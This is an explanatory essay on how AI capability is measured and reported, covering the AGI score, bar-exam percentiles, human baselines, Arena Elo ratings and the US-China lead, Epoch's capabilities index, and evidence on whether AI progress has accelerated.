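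It helps that psychological theory fixed the list before anyone tested a model on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, counts this in the score's favour, because nobody can quietly drop the areas where a favourite system does badly. But psychologists did not supply the equal weights or the adapted tests. The paper also criticises the definition for leaving unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would count as AGI.

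The most common objection is that the framework adds up separate scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls it a flat checklist. A system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would earn 9 points for its speed, though it is doubtful that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects to the ordinary average because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores together, lets them do so much less. But it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because each scores zero for storing memories, and this would hide all the progress between them.

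Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say that the weights are one choice among many, that a system scoring 90% overall but with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and that people should publish the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the ten scores.

The total is most misleading when people read it as a distance. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so there is no pace from which to estimate when that score will rise. An estimate based on the total misses this. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4, so at the same pace the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years. The 100% mark represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean 57% of a typical graduate's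 ability. Many people with a college degree would presumably score below 100%.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Percentiles avoid the problem of weights, but they depend on the comparison group. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure widely. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) found no source for it in OpenAI's technical report, which documented the percentiles for the other exams. The figure matches an unofficial chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score well below first-time test-takers.

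| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90 | 69 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 to 48 | 15 |

GPT-4's score is 298 points in every row. The figures in the last two rows are rougher because Martínez had no official distribution and estimated one from published averages and pass rates, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez also doubts GPT-4's essay marks because the graders did not follow the official procedure.

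The right row depends on the question. The most common pass mark is 270, so GPT-4 would have passed in most states whatever its percentile. The last row is the right one for comparing it with lawyers. There it is about average overall and poor at essays, which are the half of the exam closer to legal work. The top-10% claim was most often read as a comparison with lawyers, and for that comparison it was badly wrong.

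Percentiles also exaggerate some differences in performance and understate others. Test-takers' scores cluster in the middle, so someone who gains a few points there passes many people, while the same gain near the top passes hardly anyone. Among first-time test-takers, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. That is a large improvement, but most of the 60 percentile points come from passing the many people who scored near the middle.

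A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the model. The bar exam at least has thousands of human test-takers, but most benchmarks have a much weaker baseline. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual faults: small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and no margin of error.

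ImageNet is a well-known test in which programs label photographs. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), staff and a few friends took the test to set a standard for untrained people. Five people scored between 74% and 89%. The standard for trained people comes from two annotators, the better of whom had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images. In 2015 a program had an error rate of 4.5%, which made it superhuman by this standard. But with only 1,500 images, the annotator's score has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

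### How far apart people are

An AI could spend decades within the human range if people's abilities vary widely, but if people are all much alike, it could go from below nearly everyone to above everyone before anybody had time to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, argues that the range is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he says that the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein in everyday life because we deal only with other people. On a longer scale that begins with a mouse and a chimp, the idiot and Einstein are close together near the low end, and the scale continues far above them. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander explains the reasoning that the difference between two people is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimp, whether judged by the evolutionary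 work involved, the number of neurons or the structure of the brain.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents the opposite case by looking at what people achieve, where the differences are huge. In one study of research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. On most tasks some people can do almost nothing, so the human range extends to the bottom of the scale.

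Much of this disagreement is about what the scale measures. Similar brains can perform very differently, just as runners with nearly identical bodies differ severalfold in speed. AI Impacts also warns against inferring much about AI from human variation. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if better brains were very hard to design. Similarly, removing a random part makes a machine worse even if the machine is hard to improve.

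The same measurements can give opposite impressions on different scales. Chess players have Elo ratings, a log-odds scale on which every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player, 2882 for the highest human rating on record and 3558 for the best program in July 2020. The program's rating comes from a separate list, so the comparison is approximate. The table places these four on a line from the beginner to the program, first by rating and then by odds of beating the beginner.

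| Player | Position by rating (log-odds) | Position by odds |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0% | 0% |
| Average player | 25% | less than 0.001% |
| Best human | 75% | 2% |
| Best program | 100% | 100% |

People fill three quarters of the line when it is drawn by rating, but only the first fiftieth when it is drawn by odds, as in Yudkowsky's picture. An odds scale pushes together everyone below whoever is at the top, so the picture changes if we remove the program and end the line at the best human. The average player then sits next to the beginner and the champion is alone at the far end, which looks like strong evidence for a wide human range.

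Log-odds seem the better choice for such a drawing, because lengths placed side by side on a line add up, while odds combine by multiplying. The gap from beginner to average player is 700 points, and the gap from average player to champion is nearly 1,400, about twice as large. In odds, the second gap is about 50 times the first (2,900 to 1 against 56 to 1). That makes little sense as a width, since two steps of 700 points would take an average player slightly past the champion. Someone who cares about the results of games could still reasonably prefer odds, as long as they don't add them up. Neither scale has a place for the mouse or the chimp, since they don't play chess.

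Time has a natural unit, so one can also ask how many years AI took to cross the human range.

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner, 1956–61 | above the best human, 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | strong professional, 2018 | about 21 |
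| ImageNet | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The endpoints are partly a matter of judgement. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player, and on informed guesses for the early years because the first programs did not enter tournaments. For *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, AI Impacts drew mostly on Wikipedia and found discrepancies there. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that the comparison in that computer game depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than a person can.

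These figures are evidence against a narrow human range, at least in games, where programs took decades to get from beginner to champion. But calendar time depends on money and attention as well as difficulty, and each of these systems did only one task. Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet much faster, though the gap in skill between a few friends and the better of two annotators is probably much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and Kasparov. The bar exam suggests a narrow range, because general-purpose models went from below almost all first-time test-takers to above most of them in a single generation. The time AI takes to cross the human range seems to vary too much between tasks, and between kinds of AI, for us to infer much about general ability from games.

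### A scale based on everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues propose to replace the various human baselines with one, the whole world population. They describe each test question by how much it demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as attention, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each demand has a level from 0 to 5 or more, which a language model assigns by following published guidelines called ADeLe. The levels are supposed to reflect how few people in the world would succeed. If p is the share of people who would answer correctly, then

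level = −log_B(p)

where B is the base, the factor by which the share of successful people falls with each level. With a base of 10, a question that a tenth of humanity can answer is at level 1, one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2, and so on.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so p has to be an estimate. The researchers took questions with known human success rates from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the UK Biobank health study, and a benchmark that 189 British and American residents had taken. They then told a language model who had taken each test and asked it to predict the world population's success rate, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting. For example, one PISA question asked fifteen-year-olds to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. Of those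 tested, 19% succeeded, and the model had to estimate what percentage of all living people would.

They checked the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave the model the success rate of one group, such as younger people or a single country, and had it predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, its predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. They would have been off by 6.8 points if they had assumed the group was typical, so the adjustment helped. On TIMSS, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, against 12.9 with no adjustment, and they tracked the true rates less closely (correlations of 0.53 to 0.71, against 0.83). The two sets of figures may not be perfectly comparable, but the language models seem to have added little or nothing on TIMSS.

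The TIMSS errors also differed between groups of countries. Predictions correlated with real results at about 0.59 in a group made up mostly of English-speaking and other Western nations, but at only 0.02 in another that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent everyone in the world, because most people live outside the first group.

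The main result is that the guidelines' levels are not equivalent across abilities. The original guidelines assumed a base of 10 throughout, meaning that each step up a level cuts the share of people who succeed tenfold. The estimated base was about 32 for volume (how long a task takes a competent person), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and only 1.6 for comprehension. Going from level 1 to level 3 therefore reduces the share of people who succeed about a thousandfold for volume, but only about two and a half times for comprehension. A chart that shows a model at level 3 in both would wrongly suggest that it is equally strong in both relative to people. After correcting for this, the researchers find that current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. Some of the estimates are unreliable. For understanding other minds, harder questions came out as easier,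 probably because there were too few of them.

The world population also includes babies and people with dementia, so, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, it may be easier for an AI to match than a sample of healthy, educated adults. A model could be above human level on this scale and still be far below the proficient adult who defines 100% on the AGI score. The researchers reply that the population only fixes the units, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre, and that one can then place students, doctors or any other group on the same scale.

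They also call the levels a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. This is true of rarity, since each level divides the share of people who succeed by the same number, but rarity is not quite the same as difficulty. Few people can read Basque, mainly because few have had a reason to learn it. With a base of 10, a task that only one living person can do is at about level 10, and for a task that nobody can do, p is zero and the level is infinite. So no survey of people, however representative, could measure the gap between two systems that both outperform everyone alive, even if they were far apart in ability.

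## Elo ratings and the odds of winning

In April 2026, newspapers reported that the best American AI model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure came from Elo ratings, the log-odds scale used to rank chess players. The difference between two Elo ratings has an exact meaning, but it becomes meaningless when expressed as a percentage of a rating.

### Strengths, odds and ratings

Beneath Elo ratings is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player a positive number, the player's strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

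P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

so the odds of A winning are a to b. In a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to a draw from a hat. Each player puts in some tickets, and the owner of the ticket that comes out wins. A player with twice as many tickets as the opponent wins two games in three. Strengths have a true zero, so "twice as strong" means something here, though only about games between these players.

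An Elo rating is the logarithm of the strength, multiplied by 400 and shifted by a constant:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + constant

Substituting ratings R for strengths gives the usual Elo formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The constant cancels out, so only the difference between the ratings affects the odds.

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
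| 39 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Ord prefers to use the strengths themselves, not their logarithms, because Elo's factor of 400 and its added constant are arbitrary, and a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in strength. But the logarithm gives an interval scale if the model fits. If A has 3 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 3 to 1 odds of beating C, then A should have 9 to 1 odds of beating C. Anyone can test this prediction by having A play C. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the prediction would fail and a single rating per player would be useless.

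The AI ratings come from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. In its launch post, Arena reported that the ratings predicted results between pairs of models relatively well. Arena first used the chess method, which adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight because players change. Most AI models stay the same after release, so Arena later switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which gave more stable ratings.

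### The American lead over China

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the leading ratings for March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The lead was 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

Suppose Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating. The two models would be rated 503 and 464. Claude would still have a 56% chance of winning, but its lead would now be 8.4%. If Arena subtracted 1,400 instead, the lead would be 61%.

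The constant varies in practice. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, includes an example that uses votes released in July 2025. The top model in that example has a rating of 1,124, while the leaders on the public leaderboard at the time had more than 1,400.

Anyone who wants a percentage could compare the models' strengths. Claude's strength was 25% greater than its rival's, since its odds of winning were 1.25 to 1. Dividing the lead in points by the rating makes almost any lead look small. A model with odds of 10 to 1 against Dola-Seed would have had a rating only 27% higher, and a lead calculated this way could stay below 10% until the better model was winning 70% of the time.

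Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) made the same calculation for earlier dates. It put the American lead at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* reports that the lead fell from 103 points to 23.

| | January 2024 | February 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in points | 103 | 23 | 39 |
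| Lead as a share of the Chinese rating | 9.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| The same, with 1,000 subtracted from all ratings | 92% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| American model's chance of winning | 64% | 53% | 56% |

Between the first two dates, the lead shrank by a factor of 4.5 in points, 5.4 as a share of the rating, and about 14 after the subtraction. The percentages exaggerate the narrowing because ratings at the top keep rising. A lead of 39 points would have been 3.5% of the best Chinese rating in January 2024, so it could have fallen to 2.7% with no change in points.

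The 2026 edition also revised the figure for the American lead in February 2025 from 23 points to 5. It uses ratings that Arena has adjusted for writing style, which may explain the change. By either figure, the lead grew over the following year.

The Index is still right about the longer trend. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports that in May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. With a 300-point gap, the higher-rated model wins about 85% of the time, so a fall to 56% is a large change, and 56% is a narrow lead in users' preferences. The Index also prints the ratings next to the percentages, so readers can work out the odds themselves.

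### How the percentages travelled

Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported that the lead of Arena's top model over its tenth-ranked model had shrunk from about 12% to 5% in a year. Stanford's summary for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), made the same comparison. The 5% lead was about 71 Elo points, enough for the top model to beat the tenth 60% of the time.

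The following year, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. Those earlier figures match the differences in scores on tests such as MMLU that the 2025 Index gives for the end of 2023. The 2.7% is a fraction of an Arena rating, so comparing it with the older numbers is meaningless. The article also calls the 2.7% "less than three percentage points" and describes the gap as shrinking, although the Index showed it growing from 5 Arena points to 39 in about a year.

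Some coverage was more careful. The Taiwanese article *美國 AI 投資逾 2859 億美元遙遙領先 中國模型表現差距卻不到 3%* (方, 2026) put "less than 3%" in its headline, but explained that the 39-point gap was 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating and that this figure did not show general parity.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". The figures of 2.7% in March and 6% in June must come from different scales, because 6% could hardly be a record low on a scale that had already given 2.7%. A chart combining all three figures would misleadingly show the American lead doubling in three months and then halving.

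### What people vote on

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a 56% chance of winning doesn't mean that 56% of users preferred Claude. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up 30–40% of the votes in three sets of Arena data. If 35% of votes are ties, a 39-point lead means users prefer the American model 38% of the time and the Chinese model 27% of the time.

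A tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues found that models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to tie than models with very different ones. Ties depended more on the question, and were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made them slightly better at predicting results.

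The size of a lead therefore depends on which questions people ask. Suppose one model beats another 90% of the time on hard questions, which gives it a lead of 382 Elo points. If a third of all questions are so easy that the two models always tie, and each tie counts as half a win, the stronger model's overall score falls to 77% and its lead to 207 points.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) point out in *Polyrating* that ratings for different kinds of task aren't comparable either. In early 2026 Google's highest rating was 1,494 on Arena's text leaderboard and about 1,285 on its vision leaderboard. This does not show that Google was worse at vision, because each leaderboard has its own opponents and its own constant.

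Users also vote for answers they like, which may not be correct. Long answers with headings and bold text can win votes regardless of their content. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Arena at the time, therefore added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The model estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and removes that advantage from the ratings. This is an improvement, but if good answers tend to be longer because they contain more, the adjustment may also remove some of the credit they deserve for quality.

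A small Elo lead may not mean that users prefer the higher-rated model. In 2023, the March version of GPT-4 was rated 49 points above the June version, a bigger gap than the American lead over China in 2026. Arena could not tell whether users preferred the older version, whether the users and their questions had changed, or whether the comparison was unfair because the older version had not faced newer opponents.

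### The dispute over private testing

The best-known criticism of the leaderboard is that companies could pick their best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Every rating has some random error, so the highest of many ratings is probably too high. If 27 versions were equally good and the typical error was 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high.

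They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Training on Arena data raised one model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

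In its reply, Arena said any company could test several versions, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It rejected the suggestion that private testing could add 100 points, a figure that came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so gains on it might not appear on the leaderboard.

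Arena seems to be right about the 100 points. But even 11 points is more than a quarter of the American lead in March 2026, and more than twice the revised lead of February 2025. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let companies test several unreleased versions, but the score of a model tested this way stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release.

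Arena has also kept changing its methods. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May it began correcting for two biases in a new type of vote, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. In June it added a leaderboard for agents that uses signs such as retries and users' disapproval as well as votes.

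### Chess, draws and luck

Even with perfect voting, we would still have to ask what the odds of winning measure. In a game, ability could be defined as the odds of winning. Chess is a good test of this definition because its results are clear and don't depend on votes about style.

The best chess program of 2020 had a rating 676 points above the highest human rating on record. The formula turns this into an expected score of 2% for the human, or about four draws in a hundred games. People do not beat the top programs in normal games, so direct results can't show how far behind they are. If a champion lost all of a thousand games, the best-fitting rating difference would be infinite, and the games would show only that the gap was probably more than 1,000 points. Estimating the gap means adding up rating differences through a chain of weaker programs, which relies on the formula far beyond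 the games that anyone has played.

Draws cause the opposite problem. From the normal starting position, two top programs almost always draw. If one wins two games in a hundred and draws the rest, it scores 51%, which is a lead of 7 Elo points. It might calculate much further ahead than its opponent, but that rarely matters if the opponent calculates far enough to avoid losing. In noughts and crosses, the extreme case, a careful child can draw every game against a perfect machine.

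Testers often avoid this problem by starting programs from lopsided positions, with each program playing both sides. Suppose that in 40% of these pairs of games the better program wins with the stronger side and draws with the weaker one, while in the other pairs each program wins once. The better program scores 60%, a lead of 70 points. The gap between the same two programs is 7 points with one set of starting positions and 70 with another, so it depends on the positions as well as the programs.

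Luck also narrows the gaps between ratings. If a coin toss decides half of all games, a player who always wins the other half scores only 75%, which limits their lead over that opponent to 191 points. Longer matches reduce the effect of luck and so widen the gap. In poker, for example, differences in skill are much clearer over thousands of hands than in a single hand.

An Arena vote is more like a single hand. Suppose 101 users vote independently on the same two models, with no ties, and each has a 56% chance of choosing Claude. Claude would win the majority about 87% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 330 points instead of 39. Someone who chooses a model after one conversation has little reason to care about the difference, but a company that chooses one for a million conversations might care a good deal.

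### Tasks with no opponent

Much of what people want from AI, such as a proof or a working program, involves no opponent. Success then depends on whether the model is good enough for the task, which a rating difference between two models doesn't show. If both models went from solving nothing to solving everything, the difference between their ratings would be zero before and after.

Suppose that Arena's users cared only about correctness. They vote for the right answer if only one model gets it, and otherwise declare a tie. If the first model is right with probability p and the second with probability q, independently, then the first model's share of the votes, counting ties as half, is

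p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

The Elo gap depends only on the difference between the two success rates. A 39-point lead, or 56% of the votes, means that one model is right about 11 percentage points more often than the other. They might solve 99% and 88% of the problems, or 11% and none. In the first case, either model could do most of the work, though one makes far fewer mistakes. In the second, only one is of any use. To tell these cases apart, one has to measure the models against the problems instead of against each other, which is roughly how the statistical indices built from many benchmarks work.

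## Single indices built from many benchmarks

Arena rates models by comparing them with each other. A capabilities index instead combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its designers wanted a scale that covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark, because floor and ceiling effects mean that each benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range.

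### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory. In the simplest version, a person of ability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

Apart from the constants, this is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar formula for AI, but treat a whole benchmark as one question that a model can get partly right:

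score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

With α = 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so these models are three units apart. With α = 2, models with the same two scores would be only 1.5 units apart, because on a sharper benchmark a smaller difference in capability produces the same difference in score.

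A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This works because the benchmarks have some models in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one score 50% and 88% on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one score 27% and 73% on a hard benchmark. If α = 1 for both benchmarks, the middling model is two units ahead of the old one, and the new model is two units ahead of the middling one. The new model is therefore four units ahead of the old one, though they never took the same test. The hard benchmark is also three units more difficult than the easy one. Finding α takes more overlap, such as two models that both took the same two benchmarks. If their log-odds differ by 1 on the first benchmark and by 2 on the second, α is twice as large for the second.

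The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1.81 and GPT-5 got 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-5's number is 46% higher than Claude's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful because the zero is arbitrary.

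### Data, fit and trend

The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Ho and colleagues also compared their results with time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A model's estimated capability predicted the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Single benchmarks with enough data usually predicted it less well, with a median R² of 0.62.

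When Epoch AI launched the public index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise on the index therefore corresponds to an exponential rise in the time horizon in hours, as in the example of the three models at the start.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
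| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro equals about three weeks of progress, and is well within the margin of error.

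Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The formula gives some reason to think so, since a benchmark score rises roughly in proportion to capability when the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard. Ho and colleagues add that the best models' capabilities rose in a nearly straight line over time, even though the formula doesn't use dates or computing power. Epoch AI says that some things people care about, such as the time horizon, are not linear in index points, but it holds that a steeper rise in the index means faster progress.

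### Where the intervals come from

Lewis objects that the logistic curve creates the intervals. On that curve, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% correspond to −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap is twice the first. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. On the Gompertz curve, which rises quickly from the bottom and levels off slowly at the top, the second gap is about 2.7 times the first. On its mirror image, the second gap is about 1.4 times the first.

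Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the overall picture would look much the same with another curve. The correlation is less reassuring about whether progress has accelerated, because a steady series and an accelerating one can also correlate highly. For example, the numbers from 0 to 10 correlate with their squares at 0.96, although the numbers rise by 1 each time and the steps between the squares grow from 1 to 19.

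Different assumptions would not remove the difficulty. If every benchmark were equally sharp, one more unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all of them, and the index would have true intervals, like Elo. But those intervals would measure success at answering the benchmark questions, which is not the same as ability at mathematics or programming. If we instead drop the assumption about the shape of the curve and assume only that better models score higher, we get what psychologists call Mokken scaling, which gives little more than a ranking.

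Lewis thinks a more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress slows down but each new benchmark is more sensitive to differences in capability than the last, small improvements can still produce large rises in score. The formula can in principle correct for this through α, but only if every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and steepness. On both a multiple-choice quiz and a set of research problems, for example, going from 50% to 73% would have to take the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%.

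School testing has a similar problem. When researchers join tests for different school years into one long scale, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the method. Those researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas Epoch's index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

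### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

The steeper line since 2024 could reflect faster progress or a change in the tests. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest. Lewis suspects that the new benchmarks tilted the index towards these strengths. As evidence, Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as sharp as earlier ones. Epoch's fitting procedure includes a small penalty on extreme values, and without it the figure is about 2.

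This can explain only part of the change. A sharp benchmark inflates the index only if the fit underestimates its sharpness. If the new benchmarks are twice as sharp as older ones and the fit treats them as 1.5 times as sharp, it overstates gains on them by about a third relative to gains on the older ones. That is too little to turn 6 points a year into 14. The rest would have to come from the new subject matter, from benchmarks that don't follow the curve, or from a real acceleration.

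Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks the ECI against three other measures: METR's time horizon on a log scale, an index of mathematics tests only, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and judged them by how well they predicted later results, mainly those within six months. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed an acceleration. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

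WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Lewis reads the same pattern differently. WeirdML is a single benchmark that never changed its mix of tests and is less sharp than the newer ones, so it should not show a distortion caused by new tests. In the mathematics index, the only test from before 2024 is 30–40% less sharp than the later ones. Lewis explains the time horizon in a similar way, since its longer tasks seem sharper than its shortest ones. If so, the three measures that agree may share a fault, though Lewis calls the case far from conclusive.

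The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Epoch AI points out that its three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. Both accounts are compatible with a real acceleration in those subjects and a smaller one, or none, elsewhere. Testing models from before and after 2024 on the same varied set of tasks would do more to resolve the disagreement than building another index from the same kinds of benchmark.

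### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

Ho and colleagues hoped that an index could give early warning if AI began to speed up AI research. In simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) looked for such an acceleration inside a company.

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about that organisation, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The internal and public results overlap too little for AECI scores to be comparable with Epoch's.

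According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They then estimated how much faster AECI scores had grown since October 2025 than before.

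| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

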